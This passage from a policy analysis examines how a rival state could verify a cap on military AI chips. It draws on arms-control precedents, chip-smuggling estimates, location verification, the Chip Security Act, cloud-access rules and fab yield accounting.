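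This was a remarkable change for a government that, as Baker recounts, had refused all inspections in the 1972 missile agreements for fear of espionage. The two countries also tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to the more important long-range ones. New START dropped portal monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. It might be more useful for chips, because the same plant could make capped and uncapped versions that look alike. Lookalike missiles were the original problem at Votkinsk. But searches at a chip plant would have to be more thorough, because chips fit in a coat pocket, whereas the guards at Votkinsk could ignore anything too small to hold a missile.

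Monitoring the factory did not cover missiles that had left it earlier. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had Soviet SS-23 missiles, which the INF Treaty banned. The Soviet Union had given them to its allies before signing the treaty and had left them out of its declared total because it no longer owned them. The United States accused Moscow of bad faith. A baseline declaration for chips would also have to cover those that a state had recently transferred to its allies.

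The need for flight tests also protected the treaty. A state would have had to test banned missiles in flight to keep them reliable or improve them, and radar can track those tests. A cap on chips would lack this protection because an uncapped chip needs no test that anyone outside the building could observe.

### South Africa's records and Iraq's secret sites

South Africa is the best example of a state that convinced inspectors its account of its nuclear material was complete. It built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 with a stock of highly enriched uranium that inspectors had never seen. The IAEA had to establish whether the declared stock was all the country had ever made. Nearly all the material had come from one enrichment plant, which had closed in 1990, and the government handed over the plant's daily operating records.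 It also let inspectors visit places it had not listed and question people who had worked in the program.

The inspectors' first calculations did not balance. They rechecked the records and studied the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, which indicates how much enriched product a plant could have made. In 1993 the agency concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced, allowing for the uncertainties. By then President F. W. de Klerk had publicly revealed the weapons program, and the inspectors had investigated it too.

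This success depended on a government that wanted inspectors to believe it. A state determined to keep a reserve would be unlikely to volunteer its operating records. South Africa also had one main plant and a physical residue that inspectors could compare with the paperwork. A chip plant's discarded wafers and electricity bills would give a much rougher estimate of how many working chips it had shipped. Chips are easier to check in one respect, because many countries buy them from foreign manufacturers, whose sales records the Prover cannot alter.

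Iraq had accepted the same standard safeguards long before 1991. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and nuclear fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and reported no problems. Meanwhile, scientists were working on nuclear weapons in other buildings at the same complex, and the state was building a secret enrichment plant at Tarmiya. The safeguards covered declared material at declared sites, so inspectors had little authority to look anywhere else. The program became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. In June 1991, a team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

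Baker compared the track records of verification under nuclear treaties and found a clear divide between declared and undeclared sites. The strongest systems in wide use had no known major failures. The older IAEA system, designed around declared sites, repeatedly failed to find secret ones, although in every case the weapons program was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. This evidence is limited because the strongest systems faced only a few known attempts to cheat, and nobody knows how many attempts went undiscovered.

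Inspectors have mostly learned where to look for secret sites from national intelligence agencies. According to Baker, these tips seem irreplaceable because the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding undeclared sites. Inspectors' findings still matter because other governments are more likely to believe an international agency than a rival's spies. For an exempted defense pool, the Verifier would need good intelligence and the right to act on it inside a military base, which the exemption is supposed to close to inspectors.

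After Iraq, governments negotiated an additional agreement that lets the IAEA ask for access to almost any location. It is now in force in more than half of the states that the treaty bars from having nuclear weapons. A state that says it cannot provide access must try to satisfy the agency in another way. At a location the state has not declared, inspectors first take environmental samples, because work with uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify even after the equipment is gone.

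Uncapped chips leave no such particles. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that satellites could detect the heat of a hidden data center, but a lawful military data center full of capped chips gives off the same kind of heat. Inspectors following up a tip would have to reach the building while the uncapped chips were still in it.

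## Export enforcement cases and the diversion of civilian chips

An army's easiest source of uncapped chips might be a commercial data center in its own country. Nobody has observed such a diversion, and the closest evidence comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved hundreds of thousands of them there, often after a company in another country bought them openly.

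### Estimates of smuggling into China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing capacity. The estimate's 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The analysts made two estimates and combined them. One starts from the diversions that prosecutors and journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The analysts reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then divided it by the share of smuggling they thought anyone had detected. They guessed that share, partly from detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent.

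The estimated total depends heavily on the guessed detection rate. If the known cases really account for 150,000 diverted H100-equivalents, a detection rate of 10 percent implies a total of 1.5 million, 25 percent implies 600,000, and 80 percent implies fewer than 190,000.

The other estimate starts with dealers inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Reporters found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, usually between about 200 and 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the estimate based on diversion.

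The two figures are close, which is mildly reassuring, but some of the same chips probably appear in both. Epoch AI combined the estimates by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the range. The combined range starts at 290,000, while the separate ranges start at 180,000 and 230,000. If the two estimates share an error, the true uncertainty is wider than the combined range.

Customs figures also suggest that chips are being smuggled to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

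For a Verifier, these estimates mainly show how uncertain the import line in the national account could be. Counted in chips instead of H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's range runs from 211,000 to 1.09 million, a span of about 875,000. In the invented account of 5 million uncapped chips with a 2 percent error, the 90 percent range spans only 329,000. Epoch AI's estimate covers only chips and servers that physically entered China in breach of US rules. It leaves out computing rented abroad and dies (chips not yet packaged) from foreign factories.

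These methods also cannot show who has the chips now, because they count a smuggled chip the same way whether it is in a start-up's server or an army laboratory. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) came somewhat closer to identifying users by combining Chinese government records with trade and corporate data, and traced some restricted chips to universities. But a state that planned to break an agreement would presumably stop publishing such records.

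### Supermicro and Megaspeed

The largest case on Epoch AI's list involves Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that redirected them to China. Epoch AI puts the shipments at about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment gives specifics for only $510 million worth of these servers, which reached China between April and May 2025. At the whole scheme's average value per H100-equivalent, those servers amount to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, more than the computing capacity of the entire invented defense pool.

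Prosecutors also allege that the front company could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered. Under an agreement, inspectors could apply the same test before examining any chips, by comparing a buyer's orders with its floor space and power supply. But enforcement can be slow. In this case, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the allegations public. The allegations remain unproven, and they can't be used to estimate how many similar schemes went undetected.

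Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 that it did not find. A Verifier would perform the same subtraction for a whole country.

Such a gap shows that chips are missing from a count, but not where they went. They could be in China, in a warehouse or at a site nobody visited, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none. With a chip registry, Nvidia would have known which 50,000 chips to ask for.

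In a third case, more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that exporters compare a customer's declared use with public records of its business. That would catch a careless front company, but drug companies do use AI, so an order from one may not look suspicious.

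### Locating chips after a sale

Several proposals would have chips help to prove where they are. The leading method, ping-based location verification, times a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds comes from a chip no farther away than

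distance = 200 × t / 2 kilometers.

A reply after one millisecond puts the chip within 100 kilometers of the server, or within 150 if the signal could have traveled by radio at the full speed of light. Slow equipment and indirect cables can make a chip seem farther away than it is. The owner can't make it seem closer, unless someone has extracted the private key and put it in a computer near the server.

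In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy compared this method with satellite positioning and judged it harder to fake, though much less precise. The institute considered a version that needs only new software to be feasible and relatively cheap.

In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made a broader comparison that covered physical inspections, video inspections, mailing chips to an inspector, inventory software, and several ways for a chip to report its position. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security.

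The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Feldgoise still recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results. Chips found per dollar is a sensible measure for an export agency that needs leads and has little money. A Verifier worried about 1,000 hidden H100s would care more about the chance of missing them, and two rival powers could afford many inspectors.

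Accuracy is a bigger problem for a defense agreement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to detect a move across town. Avellar adds that the method reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because chips must be running to reply.

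The two methods work much better together. Suppose a country has 1 million uncapped chips in civilian data centers, and 10,000 of them are not answering pings. The operators say these are all in storage or awaiting repair, but the army has taken 1,000 of them. To have a 95 percent chance of picking a missing chip from the full list, inspectors would have to ask to see about 3,000 chips. If they pick only from the silent chips, about 30 are enough. The army could keep its 1,000 chips off the silent list by letting them answer pings from a nearby base, but then a secret site would need a working connection to the Verifier's servers.

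Owners could also attest that they still have their chips. This is cheap, and prosecutors could charge owners who lie. Video is more convincing, but Avellar warns that an owner could stage it or generate it with AI. Mailing in the chips shows that the owner still has access to them, but not where they were the day before.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make some of these checks compulsory for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the bill's main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported advanced chips to have a security mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. The department could choose pings, periodic on-site audits or other methods. It would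 also have to make companies report any failure to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, and any sign of tampering.

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects to the word "periodic" because an owner who knows when auditors are coming can prepare for them. The deadlines are also longer than in the original bill of May 2025, which gave the department 180 days for the first requirement. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. Another provision would allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman wants this record to be mandatory because it could later help verify a treaty.

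Supporters attached the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers wanted to add three export control measures to the bill and that the Chinese government was already objecting. The R Street Institute complained in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that this route was stifling debate. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures when Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on December 3. Congressional leaders had not yet released the combined text, so the act is not law and its final wording may differ from the March version.

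In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could of course track the chips. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked.

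Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone would not settle the matter, but Nvidia's later conduct supports him. On November 30 the company announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States (newer cloud companies that buy its chips and rent out computing) to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses signal delay and data from the servers (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia also plans on-site inspections (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

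The industry association may still be right about harder cases. The software works for customers who want to keep buying chips, but it has not been tested against a government with its own laboratories and unlimited access to the hardware. The act would also cover only chips in foreign countries. It would help the United States find American chips in Malaysia, but it would not give China information about chips inside the United States, or give either country information about chips that China makes for itself.

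### When the government takes the chips

Smugglers have to get past customs officers and prosecutors and find customers, and reporters found the dealers through their search for customers. A government that wants its own companies' chips has none of these problems. It can move them from a state-owned cloud company to a ministry, buy a data center through a contractor, or requisition the chips in an emergency, and the paperwork could be genuine. The US Defense Production Act already lets the president require companies to put defense orders first.

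Smuggling figures may understate what a state could divert, because the smugglers succeeded while the US government was trying to stop them. But the figures come from a trade in which nobody kept a full registry and inspectors rarely visited, so they probably exaggerate how easily chips would leave a closely monitored building. There are no data on how many chips would leave such a building if its own government wanted to divert them.

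The table sorts the main checks by what remains of them when the government itself is the cheat.

| Check | Against a smuggler | Against the state |
|---|---|---|
| Export licenses and prosecution | Deter some sales and punish some offenders | No use, since the government would have to prosecute itself |
| Owner's attestation | Makes lying risky | Very weak, because the state can order or protect the lie |
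| Audit by a domestic company | Finds missing chips | Only as reliable as the government that supervises the auditor |
| Signal delay | Shows that a chip has left the country | Still works if the Verifier trusts the servers and keys, but misses local moves |
| Foreign maker's sales records | Show who bought the chips | Still work for imported chips |
| Verifier's own count at civilian sites | Finds missing chips | Still works if visits are random and inspectors check identities |

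The only checks that still work are those that the Verifier carries out itself or that rest on records outside the Prover's control, and even these need some redesign. An accurate ping needs a server near the chip, which usually means inside the Prover's territory, where the Prover could tamper with it. The Verifier could keep its servers in its embassy and consulates, but the Prover could still slow the network around them until every chip seemed hundreds of miles away. The agreement would therefore have to treat a long period of slow replies as a reason for inspections.

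Some export enforcement methods have no equivalent for a defense compute pool. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in chip shipments that they thought likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). They can do this because they have access to the shipments in transit, whereas China has no access to servers on their way from an American cloud company to the Pentagon. Half of Epoch AI's method would also fail, because an army that takes chips for its own use never offers them for sale.

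Even governments that want enforcement may neglect it. Avellar describes BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes US policy as a choice between bargaining with China and enforcing the controls robustly, with something in between more likely. If an agreement relied on each government to police its own companies, similar changes in priorities could weaken it.

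The timing of inspections matters more for keeping civilian chips out of the defense pool than it does in export control. If inspectors came on a fixed schedule, 1,000 H100s could leave a civilian data center after one visit and be back before the next. Random visits would make this risky, and permanent monitoring of the exits, as at the Votkinsk missile plant, would make it riskier. Permanent monitoring might be affordable for a few dozen very large data centers.

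The agreement needs a rule for requisition, because a government may have a real emergency. It could treat requisition like any other transfer, with advance notice and inspectors present when the chips leave, and could require that the chips go to another inspected site. A government that seized the chips without notice would be openly breaking the agreement. Unlike after a secret diversion, its rival would at least know how many uncapped chips were missing and when they left.

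### Military work on civilian chips

An army may not need to move any chips, because it can send its data to a civilian data center and get the results back over a network. The army would then be using uncapped chips even though every chip in the exempted pool was still capped and every registry entry was correct.

Chinese companies have used restricted American chips in a similar way. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, trained AI systems on about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model, through a Japanese cloud provider. Epoch AI's conversions imply that one B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the Tencent contract covers about 37,500 H100-equivalents, 50% more than the entire hypothetical defense pool.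 At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted US technology through foreign clouds.

Most of this was legal at the time, so it shows how useful remote access is but not how well anyone could hide it. It also doesn't show that armies were doing the same. Tan notes that autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions still need chips on the spot. Training large models and analyzing intelligence can be done remotely, and these are probably the tasks for which an army would most want uncapped chips.

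The United States has since restricted the practice with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that suppliers need a license to provide advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide computing with a combined total processing performance above 12 million to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule adds up the capacity of data centers that are linked to work as one, and it also applies if a center takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

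A defense agreement could borrow both features, but it would need a lower limit. Twelve million points is about 758 H100s, far more than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, and enough to complete the prohibited training run in about 15 days. The US limit also applies separately to each data center or linked group, so a customer might stay under it by renting from several unconnected ones. An agreement should add up the compute that one customer uses across all providers.

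Identifying the customer is the harder part. Tan notes that shell companies can hide who owns a business and that private networks can disguise where its users are. Nvidia now asks neoclouds for their customer lists before allocating chips to them (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). A government could easily defeat this check by issuing genuine registration papers to a company that exists only to serve the army. Location checks don't identify the customer either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

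A rule banning military customers from uncapped chips would therefore be easy to evade. The rule that every chip must be either capped or open to checks on its use avoids this problem, because inspectors would only need to confirm that a computation was within the agreed limits, not whose it was. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor their customers' work, partly to protect privacy, but that they have the technical means to do so.

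This rule has a drawback for the whole agreement because it relies on checking computations, which Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet do. Military sites would be exempt from these checks, but civilian sites would still need them. Otherwise, an army whose own pool fully complied with the rules could do its prohibited training in a commercial data center.

Negotiators would also have to decide what the cap is for. If the aim is only to prevent dangerous training, they can let the army rent uncapped chips to run finished models for intelligence analysis. If it is also to limit a rival's military strength, the computing the army rents should count toward a ceiling on its total, and inspectors would have to know who rents the chips. The army could also copy a model trained lawfully on civilian chips into the exempted pool, where inspectors would not see how it was used. Neither a hardware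 cap nor a rule on remote access would prevent that, so a state that wanted to prevent it would have to negotiate a separate limit on the models themselves.

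## Production data and the monitoring of domestic chip factories

A state that makes its own chips can equip its army without renting or diverting any. The chips go straight from a domestic factory to a ministry without crossing a border or appearing in a foreign company's sales records, so the Verifier has to start with the factory.

### Steps that inspectors could watch

AI chip production has four main steps. Fabrication plants (fabs) make the logic dies that do the computing, other plants stack memory dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging plants join the two, and test lines reject defective parts.

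Outside China, a few companies control most of these steps. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at about 90 percent, and say that most AI chips use a process that probably only two or three plants can run. Koopmanschap and Barten count three makers of HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and only one maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns (ASML of the Netherlands). They argue that with so few plants, governments could track every new chip or, if that failed, halt production.

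China has a separate supply chain. SMIC makes logic dies for Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the country's leading AI processors, and CXMT is the main domestic source of HBM. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, describe a further network of fabs that they believe Huawei owns and staffs, alongside a growing set of shell companies. There are still few plants, but a Verifier could not assume it knew who controlled each plant or what the plant made.

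### Estimates of Chinese output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing capacity of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 percent of the capacity Epoch expects Nvidia to ship, and no more than 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch's range, but it is 35 times the capacity of the hypothetical defense pool.

The estimate depends mainly on memory. Half of the chips, 750,000, are 950PRs, which probably use a cheaper and slower memory than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 430,000 are older 910Cs that use foreign HBM, some stockpiled before US controls took effect and some smuggled. The rest are 950DTs, 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because they come from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

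Patel and colleagues were much more pessimistic in September 2025. They expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and thought CXMT's output would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. That is close to Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether Huawei could find other memory or design chips that don't need HBM.

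Some forecasts also count different things. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports a plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. Each 910C contains two dies, so that would be enough for up to 800,000 910Cs. The die count includes dies already in Huawei's inventory and relies on the company's own guesses about how many will work. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* says the plan includes about 600,000 finished 910Cs. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses the highest figure, two million chips, as a deliberately generous assumption and still puts Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

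Huawei's Chinese rival Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, and also depends on SMIC for its wafers. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that Huawei admitted in September that it could not meet demand.

Analysts made most of these estimates to judge whether China can catch up with Nvidia, and for that purpose an error of several hundred thousand chips hardly matters. A Verifier looking for 1,000 hidden chips can use the estimates only as a rough check on a declaration.

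### The dies from TSMC

Many of Huawei's chips contain dies made by TSMC rather than by a Chinese fab. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million worth of wafers through the company Sophgo. TSMC knew how many wafers it had made but had the wrong customer in its records.

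Inspectors who watched only SMIC would have missed all of these dies. To catch them, inspectors would have to compare the number of dies entering China's packaging plants with the number leaving its fabs, and find out where any surplus came from.

The comparison would also reveal dies that never reach a packaging plant. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make more Ascend dies in 2025 than Huawei had HBM to complete. An army can't use loose dies, but they take up little space and could become finished chips once memory arrived. A baseline declaration should therefore list dies and HBM as well as chips. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpiles this year. Both forecasts come from models rather than counts of the remaining stock.

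### Production for the US military

American companies design the most powerful chips, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, so chips bound for American buyers do cross a border. TSMC's records would give China evidence from outside Washington's control. Taiwan's status makes access to those records delicate, but Scher and colleagues point to a precedent. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

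The quantities are also much larger. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s worldwide in 2026. One-tenth of 1 percent of that would be 23,000 H100 equivalents, nearly the capacity of the whole hypothetical pool.

Some American chip production is meant for defense from the start. In September 2024 the Commerce Department announced an award of up to $3 billion to Intel for Secure Enclave, a program to expand the manufacture of advanced chips for the US government. There appears to be no public figure for the program's output, and AI chips may be only a small part of it, since armed forces also need processors for radars, radios and weapons.

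A defense-only production line would rule out drawing the army's chips at random from civilian supply. Inspectors would also have the awkward job of telling secret radar chips from secret AI chips. Die size and memory would help, because a large die packaged with HBM is unlikely to be for a radio. If those signs were unclear, engineers from both sides could measure the chip's speed without learning what it was for.

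### What a false yield can hide

A fab's account of its output depends on its yield, the share of dies that work. Suppose a fab starts 1,000 wafers a month, each with 60 dies. That is about as many as a standard 300-millimeter wafer can hold if the dies are near the maximum printable size of 850 square millimeters. With a yield of 50 percent, the fab makes

1,000 × 60 × 0.5 × 12 = 360,000 working dies a year.

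If the fab reports a yield of 40 percent, its books will show 288,000 working dies, and another 72,000 will be unaccounted for. To hide 1,000 dies, the fab would only have to understate its yield by 0.14 percentage points or leave 33 wafers out of its records for the year. Fabs carry wafers in boxes of 25, so the missing wafers would fit in two boxes.

Real fabs are larger than the one in the example. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, most of which are not for AI chips. If a state secretly used 1% of these wafers to make dies like those in the example, it would gain 216,000 working dies a year.

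An outsider cannot easily disprove a claimed yield. If defects fall at random, a die's chance of escaping them shrinks exponentially with its area. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimeters with an assumed yield of 70 percent. At the same density of defects, a die of 800 square millimeters would have a yield of

0.7^(800/137) ≈ 12 percent.

A Verifier that knew the yield of one product could use this formula to check the reported yield of another. But defects become rarer as engineers gain experience, and a fab whose yield rose from 40 to 50 percent could keep reporting 40 percent. SMIC's yields are known to be low, which makes such a report more believable.

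Counting rejects would work better than disputing the fab's claimed yield. The hypothetical fab prints 720,000 dies a year, and each must be accounted for as either a working die or a reject. If its true yield were 50 percent but it claimed 40 percent, it would have to show inspectors 432,000 rejects and would have only 360,000. To cover the shortfall, it would have to hand over good dies or pass off something else as Ascend scrap, and inspectors could test for both. The count would also have to include wafers that break or fail partway through production, because otherwise the fab could report good wafers as broken.

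The first count would have to include unfinished chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that Huawei's Ascend chips take about eight months to go from wafer to finished chip, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes. At that pace, the hypothetical fab would have 8,000 wafers in progress on the day an agreement took effect, enough for 240,000 working dies.

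### Three ways to hide production

According to Baker, a state could make chips secretly by under-reporting a declared fab's output, placing undeclared machines in a declared fab, or building an undeclared fab.

To detect under-reported output, Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines or their power supplies, checking what the fab buys, and inspecting everything that leaves. The first two methods are good at finding hidden wafers. For example, a fab that buys 13,000 blank wafers a year but reports processing 12,000 has to account for the other 1,000. But neither method would reveal a falsely reported yield, because working and defective dies use the same materials and machine time. To catch that, inspectors need to watch the test line and the scrap, and search people and packages at the exits.

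To find undeclared machines in a declared fab, inspectors would search the production floor and check the building against its declared plans for secret rooms. They would also watch the entrances, because a secret production line would need parts brought in before it could make any chips. This may be the easiest of the three cases to detect, because chip-making machines are large, need clean air and steady power, and come from a limited number of suppliers. Inspectors could check those suppliers' sales.

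Baker relies on satellites, suppliers' sales and challenge inspections to detect undeclared fabs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also proposes watching for the construction of new fabs, and suggests that satellite images and electricity use could confirm that a closed fab stays closed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that only hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to advanced AI development, chip design or fabrication, and suggests that governments could therefore try to confirm that none had joined a secret project.

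Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret fab for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to be feasible today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. A defense cap could make the task easier than they assume. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance of 8,000. That is above the hypothetical limit of 5,000, so the chip would be uncapped, even though it is made with an older type of process than Nvidia's best chips. A secret fab would therefore have to match SMIC rather than TSMC, though even that would be very hard.

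Huawei's expansion suggests that a large fab is hard to hide, but that its purpose may not be. Patel and colleagues could follow the construction of new clean rooms from outside the company, but were less sure what the fabs would make and how much. A Verifier might therefore find every fab and still be deceived if an operator falsely claimed that its fab made phone chips.

### Tracking lithography machines

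Fabs need lithography machines to print advanced circuits, so several proposals would track these machines as well as chips. EUV machines are the obvious place to start because ASML makes them all. A register of EUV machines would cover most of the world's AI chip production, but it would miss SMIC, which can't buy them because of export controls.

SMIC uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older technology, and prints the finest layers in several passes. Patel and colleagues say that one ASML model, the NXT:1980, can make chips of this class if the owner accepts lower output and more defects, and that ASML may sell it to China. The same machines make ordinary chips for phones and other products. A register that covered Chinese AI chips would therefore have to include many machines with lawful civilian uses, and a machine's location would reveal little about what it was printing.

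Inspectors would learn more from usage records. Because each fine layer needs several exposures, 1,000 hidden wafers would take a lot of machine time. Inspectors could compare the exposures logged by a sealed counter with the number of wafers the fab reported. A fab might explain some extra exposures as tests or repeated work, so the comparison would be more likely to catch a large secret run than a batch of 33 wafers.

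The equipment makers' sales records could supply most of the initial register, but they would have gaps. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chip-making equipment in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, who add that restricted machines can still reach China through third countries. Huawei has also set up a company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign tools, and its machines would not appear in foreign makers' records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that tracking equipment and materials would take one to three years to set up, compared with less than a year for fab inspections. According to the same paper, raw materials are probably not specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking.

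Koopmanschap and Barten think equipment tracking will become more important as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, because a smaller and simpler secret fab would then be enough.

### Article VI of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft

Under Article VI of the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for their institute, international monitors would track every new AI chip from fabrication until its installation in a declared data center. They would monitor HBM and logic production, packaging, testing and assembly, and would oversee the closure or conversion of any monitored plant.

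Baker explains how inspectors might detect each kind of cheating, whereas Article VI leaves the methods to an annex and mainly covers what happens if they fail. If monitors cannot track production, production must stop until they can. This puts the burden on the Prover, because a fab that keeps inspectors away from its test line loses the right to make AI chips, although the operators of a secret fab would ignore the order to stop.

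The article would normally let members sell each other AI chips under tracking, but a sale of chip-making equipment would need the consensus of the treaty's executive council. Scher and colleagues explain that chips last only a few years, while a state that joined, built up its factories and then withdrew could make chips for many years. The council could also limit total annual production. That would help with a defense exemption, because a state with little spare factory capacity would have fewer wafers to hide.

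Article VI would need one large change to fit such an exemption. It requires every new AI chip to go to a place where inspectors can check its use, which rules out uninspected military sites. Negotiators would have to add an exception for chips with a cap certificate, and production monitors would have to make sure that no other new chips went to those sites.

### Two versions of one design

That is hardest when capped and uncapped chips come from the same design. Huawei's two 950 models share a compute die but differ in their memory. The 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, and the 950DT has 4. If an agreement limited bandwidth to 2 terabytes a second, only the 950PR would comply, and nobody could tell from an unpackaged die which model it would become.

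A speed cap could work in a similar way. An Ascend 950 contains two compute dies and scores about 8,000, so a version with only one would score about 4,000 and pass the invented limit. If the fab made 360,000 working dies and declared 100,000 one-die chips for the army and 130,000 two-die chips for civilian data centers, the account would balance:

100,000 × 1 + 130,000 × 2 = 360,000.

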